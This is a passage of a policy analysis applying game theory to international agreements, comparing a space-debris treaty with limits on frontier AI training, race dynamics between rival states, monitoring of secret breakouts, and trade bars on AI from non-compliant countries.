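| Abatement needed | Each supplies if all cooperate (loss) | Each supplies if acting in its own interest | Chance of catastrophe | Loss per country |
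|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 20 (200) | 20 | 0% | 200 |
| 85 to 115 | 23 (264.5) | 23 | 0% | 264.5 |
| 80 to 120 | 24 (288) | 20 | 50% | 600 |
| 50 to 150 | 30 (450) | 0 | 100% | 800 |

A little uncertainty makes the countries do more, because they insure themselves against the worst case. If the uncertainty is too great, the coordination problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, and they do less even though full cooperation would still leave them much better off. Uncertainty about X doesn't have this effect, because countries that are indifferent to risk can use its average.

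Barrett reaches the same general conclusion but overstates how quickly cooperation fails. His main example has 20 countries and a threshold of 600 units, and each unit is worth 1 to every country. If the threshold is known, a treaty can avoid the catastrophe when X, each country's loss from it, is at least 420.5. If the threshold lies between 590 and 610, Barrett puts the minimum X at 8,703, but the model's payoffs give about 590. To be certain of avoiding the catastrophe, each country would supply 30.5 units. A country that cut one unit would save about 29.5, after subtracting the benefit it gives up, but would add a one-in-twenty chance of losing X. No country therefore gains from the cut if X/20 is at least 29.5. Barrett's figure is too high because it multiplies a different condition by the number of countries.

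With wide uncertainty, the corrected minimum for X is still far above the level at which the countries would be better off eliminating the risk together. For a range of 450 to 750, the minimum is about 10,950, while that level is only 153.

### Testing the theory with students

Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested these predictions in a laboratory at the University of Magdeburg and described the experiment in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). In it, 400 students played in groups of ten for real money. Each could buy ten poker chips at 10 cents apiece and ten more at €1 apiece. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

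When the students knew that their group needed 150 chips to avoid the loss, eight of the ten groups succeeded. All ten succeeded when the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. None of the ten succeeded when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and none did when both the threshold and the loss were uncertain. Average contributions fell from 150.9 chips per group with a known threshold to 77.2 with an uncertain one, even though the students facing an uncertain threshold had proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more. Four-fifths of those students then contributed less than they had pledged.

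Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. An expensive chip cost its buyer a net 95 cents, so in theory students should have bought enough chips to be safe only if the range of possible thresholds was narrower than about 16 chips (€15 divided by €0.95). With a range of 145 to 155, four groups out of ten bought enough to be certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss. In this game, cooperation broke down close to where the theory predicted, when the threshold was uncertain by about 7 per cent in either direction.

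*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews earlier experiments and reports that people cooperate more when they know a threshold exists, even if they don't know where it is, than when there is none. Where uncertainty is large, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding another punishment, such as trade restrictions.

The students in the experiments decided how much to contribute to a common fund, not whether to stay in a treaty. Nobody could leave, so nobody could respond to a departure by cutting their own contributions. The experiments therefore support the theory about thresholds but don't test the response that is supposed to keep countries in a debris treaty.

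### How well anyone knows the debris threshold

Jain and Rao leave threshold uncertainty out of their model. They argue that it matters less for debris than for climate, because scientists seem to understand debris growth better than global warming, and engineers keep refining their estimates. They add that countries have reasons to adopt national charges even without a threshold, but this claim relies on Proposition 4, which fails once the missing factor is restored.

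Recent research partly supports the first argument. *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* (Lewis and Kessler, 2025) updates a 2001 model with data from later collisions and weapons tests. The model estimates how many intact satellites and rocket stages can stay in orbit before fragments from collisions multiply without limit, even if the number of intact objects stays constant. The new data changed these critical numbers only slightly. The biggest remaining gap was in data on high-speed impacts with rocket stages.

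The number of objects in orbit had reached or exceeded the critical number at nearly all altitudes between 520 and 1,000 kilometres. In the treaty model, each extra piece of old debris adds one piece to the abatement required, and a country's costs rise with the square of its share. A large stock of old debris therefore makes the treaty harder to sustain.

Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, judged the 2025 study's result “overly pessimistic” because the study assumed that satellites cannot steer away from collisions. The revised model allows for steering and tests each large fleet, or constellation, as if it were alone in orbit. Nine of the 16 constellations examined still exceeded a critical size, some after reasonable changes to the assumed satellites. Six could produce fragments that multiply without limit, and the other three could raise the number of fragments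 to a new stable level.

The number of satellites that would cause runaway debris growth depends heavily on the type of satellite. At 700 kilometres, Lewis puts the limit at 40,272 satellites if they resemble Amazon's and 16,824 if they resemble SpaceX's larger ones. Cowboy Space Corporation has proposed a constellation of up to 20,000 satellites, which at full size would exceed the limit only if it used the larger ones. The smaller satellites would not make the plan safe either, because any number above 4,845 would raise the number of fragments to a new, higher level.

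This differs from the uncertainty in the experiments, because operators know what they are building and can tell a regulator. But it means a treaty would need limits for low orbit that varied with altitude and satellite design, and the parties would have to agree on the model used to calculate them. A dispute over whether satellites can reliably avoid collisions would then become a dispute over how much each country had to do.

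The catastrophe's slow pace is a further problem. Jain and Rao represent decades of damage as a single loss and value it at the lowest possible discount rate, which gives future losses the most weight. Governments may give them less. At a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, a loss of 800 that arrives in fifty years counts as only about 113 today. That is less than the 200 each country pays in the first example, so the treaty would fail even if everyone knew exactly where the threshold was. At 1 per cent, the same loss counts as about 486, and the treaty holds.

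### Countries that might accept a ruined orbit

The argument assumes that every country wants to avoid the catastrophe. Jain and Rao acknowledge that military rivalry could change this. A country might prefer to have a rival's satellites destroyed even if it lost its own, especially if it relied on satellites less. Suppose a country would lose 800 in a catastrophe but valued the damage to its rival at 700. Its net loss would be only 100, so it would refuse to pay 200 to prevent the catastrophe. If it left the treaty, the other countries could not shift more of the work to it, because it would not do the work they stopped doing.

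Rivalry can also favor cooperation, because armed forces that depend on satellites have a strong reason to protect orbit, which would raise X above its commercial value. Jain and Rao therefore think their model could either overstate or understate the prospects for cooperation. They also warn that tests of anti-satellite missiles could create so much debris that no feasible abatement would prevent catastrophe. The threat of catastrophe would then no longer deter countries from leaving the treaty, since it would happen whether or not they left.

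## Whether a limit on AI training creates the same incentives

The debris treaty can shift work onto a country that leaves it, but only because it makes no difference which country removes a piece of debris. AI training is different because, if a single training run could produce a system that escapes human control, no amount of restraint elsewhere makes that run safe.

### Why restraint does not add up

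A country can remove more debris than it creates, but once it has stopped training frontier models, it has no further restraint to offer, however dangerous another country's training becomes.

Public goods benefit everyone, whether or not they contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, sorted these goods by how the contributions combine. Usually they add up, as with sacks of grain in a common store, where one village can give more to make up for another that gives less. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets the level for everyone, and under the weakest-link rule, the smallest does. If three villages on a flood plain each build one stretch of the river wall, and two stretches are three metres high but the third is only one metre, the water comes in at one metre and the extra height on the other two is wasted.

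In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett separates aggregate efforts, which depend on what all states do together, from weakest links, which depend on the states that contribute least. Mutual restraint, or agreeing on what states ought not to do, is a separate category. A debris treaty is an aggregate effort, while a training limit is mutual restraint and also close to a weakest link.

Weakest-link theory seems to favour a training limit. Hirshleifer showed that free-riding does much less damage to weakest-link goods, since a village that leaves its own stretch of flood wall low will flood whatever its neighbours build. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly supported this prediction in laboratory experiments. But the theory does not account for the advantage a country may gain over others by breaking a training limit they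 keep, whereas a village that neglects its wall only saves labour.

One country's restraint can reduce the risk of catastrophe, but not below the risk the other country creates. If two countries each carry out training with an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is 36 per cent, and it falls to 20 per cent if one of them stops. The size of the reduction depends on the model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes for illustration a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if two rivals both press ahead and 20 per cent if only one does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that only the winner's precautions affect the risk. In its model, two equally capable countries that race face a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one pauses, the chance falls only to about 12 per cent, because the country still racing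 will probably win.

Some people who favour racing have in mind something closer to a best shot, in which a responsible country finishes first and then protects everyone else. Gan's simulations suggest that the risk depends heavily on whether the first country can do this. In a scenario where an unrestrained race would very probably end in catastrophe, a 24-month pause by both countries cuts the chance of catastrophe to 7 per cent if the first to finish can end the danger from the other's programme. The chance is 79 per cent if the second programme runs to completion. The second country is the weak link because Gan assumes that it learns about safety only half as fast.

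### When the others train too

The debris treaty's members respond to a departure by abating less. If a country breaches a training limit, the equivalent response is for the others to resume training, which leaves both sides running dangerous programmes. The country that broke the limit can't make up for the others' training by restraining its own. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent while both countries keep the agreement, 20 per cent after one breaks it, and 40 per cent once the other responds.

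Resuming training still punishes the country that broke the agreement, by taking away its lead. But the extra danger from that training falls on every country, including the one doing the punishing and those that had no part in the dispute. Under the debris treaty, by contrast, responding to a violation lowers the members' costs.

The resumed race could also be worse than the one the agreement interrupted. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on chips that can prove how they are used, point out that countries under an agreement that only checks compliance would still own large amounts of compute. If the agreement collapsed, they could use all of it for the forbidden training at once. Aarne and Petrie add that the prospect of such a collapse might discourage breaches.

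Uncertainty about the catastrophe threshold weakens that deterrent. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous training run would need, and better algorithms keep lowering the figure. In the laboratory, cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain by about 7 per cent either way, whereas for AI the plausible range covers several factors of ten. Suppose, for illustration, that the dangerous level lies between 10^26 and 10^29 operations and that each tenfold step is equally likely to contain it. A country that doubled its run from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 would add only about a 10 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, and it would keep all of any advantage it gained. Warnings might narrow the range, but they would have to be very precise. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes an experiment in which groups received a warning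 halfway through the game. Warnings that narrowed the threshold to within 10 per cent encouraged cooperation but did not reliably prevent the loss, and those that narrowed it to within 30 per cent did not help. An AI accident seems unlikely to reveal a compute threshold even to within 10 per cent.

### The dispute over whether racing pays

The usual case against a limit is that if one country doesn't build the most powerful AI, its rival will. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who called a safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024. On this view the choice is a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that breaks the limit gains a decisive strategic advantage if its rival keeps it, and avoids a decisive disadvantage if its rival breaks it too.

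Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premise about advantage but draw the opposite conclusion. Their subject is superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly everything. They argue that rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished if superintelligence could overcome a great power's nuclear deterrent. A system powerful enough to defeat other countries' armed forces could also destroy the country that built it if that country lost control. If the country kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government.

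They therefore rank the outcomes as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. In the coordination game at the start of this report, the threshold after the trade penalty was one in two.

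Katzke and Futerman also doubt that any realistic commitment could change a country's choice when its survival is at stake. If they are right, a trade penalty would be too small to matter. But under the payoffs they assume, it would also be unnecessary, because neither country wants to race alone.

The payoff of 2 is low because they assume that states care about security above all and that a lone winner would probably not be secure. If a government thought it could control the technology and valued supremacy at more than 10, the prisoner's dilemma would return. Even their cautious states may race. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control, so it builds. To prevent this, an agreement would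 have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

Roussel and colleagues quantify how bad a catastrophe must look before restraint is the better choice. Two of the seven are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but their model does not assume that a moratorium would hold. In the model, a country that develops superintelligence safely scores 1. If the winner takes all, the loser scores 0. In a catastrophe, both countries score −C, where C is the severity of the catastrophe.

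Each country either pauses, which removes the danger but slows the country down, or races, which carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. If two equally capable countries both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, worth 0.5. Racing against a rival that pauses raises the chance of winning to about 82 per cent and is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6. If the rival races, a country does better to pause only when C is above about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9 there are two equilibria, one where both countries pause and one where both race, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Below 1.6 the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

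The table applies their formulas to two other cases.

| Two equally capable countries | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Loser still gets 0.3 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, but racing raises the chance of winning only to 68% | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

When one country is ahead, the follower is harder to keep in an agreement than the leader. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both countries behaved alike, and the winner takes all. The leader then does best to pause, even if the follower races, once C is above about 1.4. The follower can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, so it pauses only if C is above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races. This unequal case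 may be the more realistic one, since far more AI compute has gone to the United States than to China.

Aarne and Petrie get a more hopeful result from a simpler test. They give each country 1 for keeping the agreement and 0 for either losing the race or suffering a catastrophe. Keeping the agreement is then the better choice if

(value of winning) × (chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (chance that the first to break the agreement wins) < 1.

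With a win worth 1.5 and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a country would need at least a 74 per cent chance of winning for a breach to be worthwhile. If a win were worth 2, 56 per cent would be enough. A sufficiently dangerous race is never worth starting, whatever the odds of winning, but the paper misprints the condition for this. If U is the value of winning, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed 1 − 1/U, not the printed 1/U. For a win worth 1.5, the correct threshold is one-third rather than two-thirds.

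These two models differ mainly over what countries get from keeping an agreement. Aarne and Petrie assume that it preserves the balance of power, so a country that breaches it gives up a certain payoff of 1. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause only postpones the contest, and each country has an even chance of eventually losing everything. Winning is therefore worth twice as much as staying in the agreement. Using that value in Aarne and Petrie's formula, with the 15 per cent risk and the 82 per cent chance of winning, gives about 1.4, which means a country gains by breaching. An agreement that only delayed superintelligence would be harder to keep than one that also settled how countries would share its benefits.

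The other large disagreement is over how catastrophe compares with defeat. A government that regards conquest by a rival as no better than extinction has a C of 0 in the winner-takes-all case, and it will race against an equal rival. Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see catastrophe as worse, and cite the more than 30,000 people who signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause and the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration later that year. This is evidence that concern has spread, but much weaker evidence of how a government would choose between a risk of catastrophe and a risk of defeat. Roussel and colleagues also report the other side's favourite example, the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

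The technology alone does not determine whether countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have modelled both. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the two in one model, in which countries' strategies depend on the returns they earn along the way and on their beliefs about costs and timing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when the model includes risks that accumulate as AI advances.

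### An agreement with a deadline

Gan considers the harder case, a prisoner's dilemma, and asks whether monitoring and the threat to restart development could still sustain an agreement. Two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to pause frontier development for 36 months while continuing safety research. The pause is stricter than a training limit, which would still allow progress through better algorithms.

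In the example, survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control over AI is worth another 4. The countries split control equally unless one breaks out, meaning it advances in secret and the other doesn't respond in time. Active development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs below use the chances of catastrophe given earlier and exclude the cost of monitoring. The leader's payoff is listed first.

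| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If both countries pause, each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with half of control, which is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. If one successfully breaks out while the other pauses, the first gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the second gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. If both race, each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. Without monitoring, both race, because racing is worth more to each country whatever the other does.

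Suppose that monitoring reveals a breakout in time. The country that kept the agreement gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. It therefore prefers to restart, which gives its rival reason to believe the threat to restart. Restarting recovers strategic control worth 1.2, after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, but reduces the payoff by 0.6 for extra development and 0.2 for added risk to survival.

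The threat to restart training is believable because the countries are rivals. In the debris treaty, rivalry could undermine the response to a country that leaves, but here a country that cared little about strategic control would not restart. Such a country might not be tempted to break out either, but control can be worth too little to justify restarting and still be worth enough to justify a breakout. If we lower the value of control in Gan's example from 4 to 2.5, a breakout is still worth more than keeping the agreement (2.0 against about 1.8), but restarting is now worth less than waiting (0.55 against 0.6). A country could then break out knowing that its rival would do nothing. Gan excludes such cases by assumption, and they would need some other punishment, such as a trade penalty.

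A country that breaks out gets 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and 3.2 if not. If the chance of timely detection is q, it expects 3.2 − 2.2q, which is no better than the 2.5 it gets by keeping to the limit once q reaches about 32 per cent. That is enough only to make breaking out unprofitable, and a country that tried anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that figure to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times the most either country would pay.

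Each country gets 2.5 from the agreement before monitoring costs and 1.0 from racing, so if monitoring costs each country more than 1.5, they do better to race from the start. Gan sets the cost for each country at 27 times the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce during a breakout. At the beginning of the pause, the leader has 12 months to respond before the follower catches up. Monitoring with a 32 per cent chance of detecting a breakout within those 12 months costs each country 0.86, which leaves it with 1.64, well above the 1.0 from racing.

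The 12-month response window shrinks as the pause continues. It starts out longer than the six-month lead because the follower learns mostly by picking up the leader's discoveries, and fewer of these remain as it catches up. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but both keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and makes the same progress in less time. To keep the chance of detection at 32 per cent within the shorter window, the countries have to pay for more intensive monitoring.

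| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring cost to each country | Payoff from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the window has shrunk to 6.9 months and the payoff has fallen to 1.0, the value of racing. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but neither country would pay for it. The follower is no closer to the leader than on the first day. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the window would stay at 12 months and this deadline would disappear.

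How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps it going until month 31.8, when so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart before a breakout could succeed. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. If the follower makes a verified commitment to match the leader's safety research, it lasts until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both. An agreement is harder to sustain between closer rivals. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and there would be no agreement at the original cost of monitoring.

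Fear of catastrophe makes countries want the agreement but, past a certain point, also makes them unwilling to enforce it. In the scenario behind Gan's simulations, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, twice the figure in the game. At that level the leader would rather let the follower break out than join the race, so its threat to race is not credible. After six months of safety research, the risk is low enough to make the threat credible, but the cost of monitoring ends the agreement by month 10.4. With a race risk of 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the first day, but countries gain so little by avoiding the race that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

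These dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values of 1 and 4 for survival and control, and chose the monitoring cost for illustration too. The game also treats catching up with the leader as a strategic victory. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower advanced would fall behind for a time but still reach the most advanced level first. A breakout is therefore worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to coerce its rival.

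Even when all the conditions for cooperation hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to advance does better to advance too, despite the agreement. At the minimum level of monitoring the agreement is fragile. A country certain of its rival's compliance is indifferent between complying and breaking out, so the slightest doubt makes breaking out the better choice. If the countries instead paid for the most monitoring they would ever accept at the start of the pause, the chance of timely detection would rise to about 49 per cent, and each would comply if it thought the other at least 36 per cent likely to do so. However, that much monitoring would cost them their entire gain from the agreement.

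## Closing markets to AI from countries that exceed the limit

If a country exceeds a training limit, other countries could respond by refusing to buy its AI. Exceeding the limit themselves would endanger everyone. Refusing to buy is the closest AI counterpart to market-access conditions for satellites, and *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) sets out a detailed plan for it.

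### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or AI projects. They modelled it on the international bodies that check how well governments supervise airlines and shipping, and how well they fight money laundering.

A country would first have to license AI at home. In one version of the standards, developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^24 operations, and data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips would need a licence to operate. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. National regulators would inspect the companies, and the organization would audit the regulators. This arrangement would help prevent technical secrets from leaking abroad. Certified countries would then admit AI products only if no uncertified country was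 involved in the supply chain. They could also refuse to export chips to uncertified countries.

Licensing lets a developer go ahead once it satisfies the regulator, so to enforce a training limit, the standards would also have to forbid runs above the agreed level. The threshold is also out of date, since the largest known run used about 500 times as much compute. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 operations in similar proposals, all well below today's frontier.

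Aviation already works partly this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if it finds that the country does not supervise them to the international standard. In Jain and Rao's terms, this is a bilateral condition.

Importing countries have another reason to judge the country rather than the product when they regulate AI. A satellite operator uses the same satellites in several markets, but an AI developer can sell different models in different places. If importing countries checked only the product, a developer could offer them a small model that kept within the cap and train a larger one for use at home. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, every developer in that country could lose its customers in certified markets because of the larger run.

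The scheme covers only civilian AI, which means everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues expect serious dangers to appear first in the private sector, and they think military arms control will take longer. This exemption is a large gap in a training limit, because a government that wanted to exceed the cap could give the work to its armed forces and keep its certificate.

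### Making enforcement the default

A country that stops buying an offender's AI loses something too, so each country would rather leave the punishment to others. Trager and colleagues propose certifying a country only after it has written the trade bar into its own law. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, calls this "strong" enforcement. In the "basic" version, each country decides for itself whether to restrict trade. Under the strong version, enforcement continues by default, and governments would have to act together to stop it. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual collective action problem.

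They would be right if enough countries had already repealed their trade bars. Suppose nine certified countries must each exclude a tenth country's AI, at a cost of 4, and each earns 1 from selling AI products to each of the other eight. A country that repealed its bar would save 4 but lose its certificate, and with it exports worth 8, so it keeps the bar. But if five of the others had already repealed theirs, only the remaining three would close their markets to it, so repeal would save 4 and cost 3. The saving would be even larger than 4, because keeping the bar would now mean excluding those five countries as well.

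With equal markets, five countries must leave to start this collapse. If one large country bought five-eighths of each member's exports, its departure alone would be enough. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a key state's exit could set off such a cascade. Their rule therefore makes enforcement stable as long as each country expects the others to enforce, but a world in which nobody enforces is stable too.

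The countries would still have to decide together whether to withdraw an offender's certificate. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the organization's board for the states most advanced in AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Those states are also the most able to break a training limit, so they would help judge their own compliance.

Trager and colleagues argue that exclusion can change national rules, and cite the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. But complying does not require a great power to give up a possible military advantage.

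### What has become of the idea

As of December 2026, no international body certifies countries' control of AI. China proposed a world AI organization in July 2025. A post on the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that such a body should have authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance.

Existing certification applies to companies. According to the think tank CEPA, the 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess risks, document decisions and respond to problems, and private firms audit them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes using certification to give AI systems easier access to foreign markets, but a certified system could still come from a country that was exceeding a training limit. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries, partly on whether their compliance reviews or market-access arrangements cover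 AI services from abroad, but a poor result has no legal effect.

Writing the same trade bar into many legal systems would also be difficult. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore prohibit AI practices only through outright bans, while other countries allow them under conditions. An agreement drafted for one approach fits badly with the other. Only a handful of the twenty jurisdictions prohibit AI based on its capabilities rather than its use, so a training limit would be unfamiliar to most of them.

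### A coalition without the superpowers

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that a few major players could start its scheme. A late-2025 plan that eva b presented on LessWrong assumes that neither the United States nor China will cooperate at first. Under this plan, middle powers, which cannot win a race to superintelligence or stop one alone, would restrict imports of AI services from non-members and exports of AI hardware and software to them. The aim is to push the superpowers into a verification system like the one that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes for a coalition led by the United States and China.

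Penalties would rise as a country outside the system pursued more dangerous research, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would fix in advance which actions trigger which penalties, and all members would impose them together. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Rich countries would find the population requirement harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce more than a fifth of the world's output but have less than a tenth of its people, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join them.

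One critic objected that the United States could pressure members one at a time and make it attractive to leave early, even if the coalition had agreed to share the cost of retaliation. A co-author conceded that the plan's first version did not address this, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. The co-author's main answer was that governments would hold out if they were truly convinced of the danger. A country that expects superintelligence to end its independence has little reason to allow it in exchange for a trade concession.

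Heavy penalties for leaving would also make hesitant governments slower to join. The 20 per cent thresholds spare early signatories the cost of sanctions that would be too weak to work, but they let the United States pressure those signatories before enough countries have signed to form a working coalition that protects them. The authors also accept that even complete isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach.

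### How AI gets around a closed market

Conditions on satellite broadband work partly because customers cannot resell it across borders. Some AI services are similar. Developers of the most powerful American models generally keep the parameters, or weights, on their own servers and sell access online. A government can forbid its residents to open or pay for accounts.

The outputs, like satellite images, are much easier to resell. A firm in a third country can buy text or computer code from a banned model and sell it under its own name. People get around access restrictions even when the developer wants them to work. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect outputs from leading American models. A government trying to exclude a developer that wants to sell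 would have even less control over access.

The Chinese developers used these outputs to reproduce some of the American models' abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. A White House memorandum in April 2026 described the Chinese efforts as deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). In July, a White House official said that the Chinese company Moonshot may have run a covert platform for this purpose, according to the committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026).

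Distillation also makes it harder to define what a trade bar covers. A company in a certified country could keep its own training run below the cap but train on answers from a model that exceeded it. To exclude the resulting model, regulators would have to trace the source of its training data as well as count the compute.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's help. Such open-weight models are already common in American business. Airbnb told the congressional investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese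 models.

Neither company has paid the Chinese developers anything, so a ban on these downloads, unlike a charge on satellites, would have cost the developers no revenue from either company. The American companies would have borne the direct cost. A ban would still frustrate the Chinese government, which has called for an open-source AI industry with "international influence". It may also cost the developers more in future, because some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

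An open-weight model can also be hard to detect inside another product. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. IANS reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Software that customers write with Composer 2 is one step further removed from the base model. Inspecting a finished car, for example, is unlikely to reveal which model helped write the code for its brakes.

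Trager and colleagues' rule would in principle cover all these goods, but customs officers would have to rely on suppliers' records. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models in a product. Trager and colleagues cite timber certification, where records follow wood from the forest to the shop. Timber auditors can check whether a sawmill has sold more certified wood than it bought, but AI auditors would have no similar quantities to compare, because one copy of a model can do any amount of work.

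Even a tight ban on the most powerful models might keep their abilities out of the market for only a short time. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found in September 2026 that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Other abilities may take longer to spread.

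### What the importing country loses and gains

A country that excluded the best model would still have AI, but it would lose that model's advantage over the best one still on sale and would have to go through the work of switching. DoorDash thought it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but estimated that replacing one that was part of a larger system would take six months. This is a small sample, and a country would lose more by excluding a model far ahead of its rivals.

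Even politicians who regard Chinese models as a serious threat have proposed only a limited ban. The chairmen of two House committees compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American networks installed because it was cheap and which Congress later paid to remove. Yet Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen would ban the models only from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. In the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they acknowledged that the models can offer competitive performance at lower cost. A breach of a training limit might provoke a stronger response, but a ban would also have to cover ordinary businesses to put real pressure on developers.

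In return, the importing country would get less than it does from conditions on satellites. Even a plain charge on satellites reduces debris, but once a developer has trained an AI model, the model exists whether or not a particular country buys it. Excluding the model may protect the importing country from some local harms, such as dependence on a foreign supplier. Exclusion makes dangerous training elsewhere less likely only if it reduces the money available for the next run or persuades the developer's government to stop. In the short run it could make training easier, because chips that had served the lost customers would be free for training.

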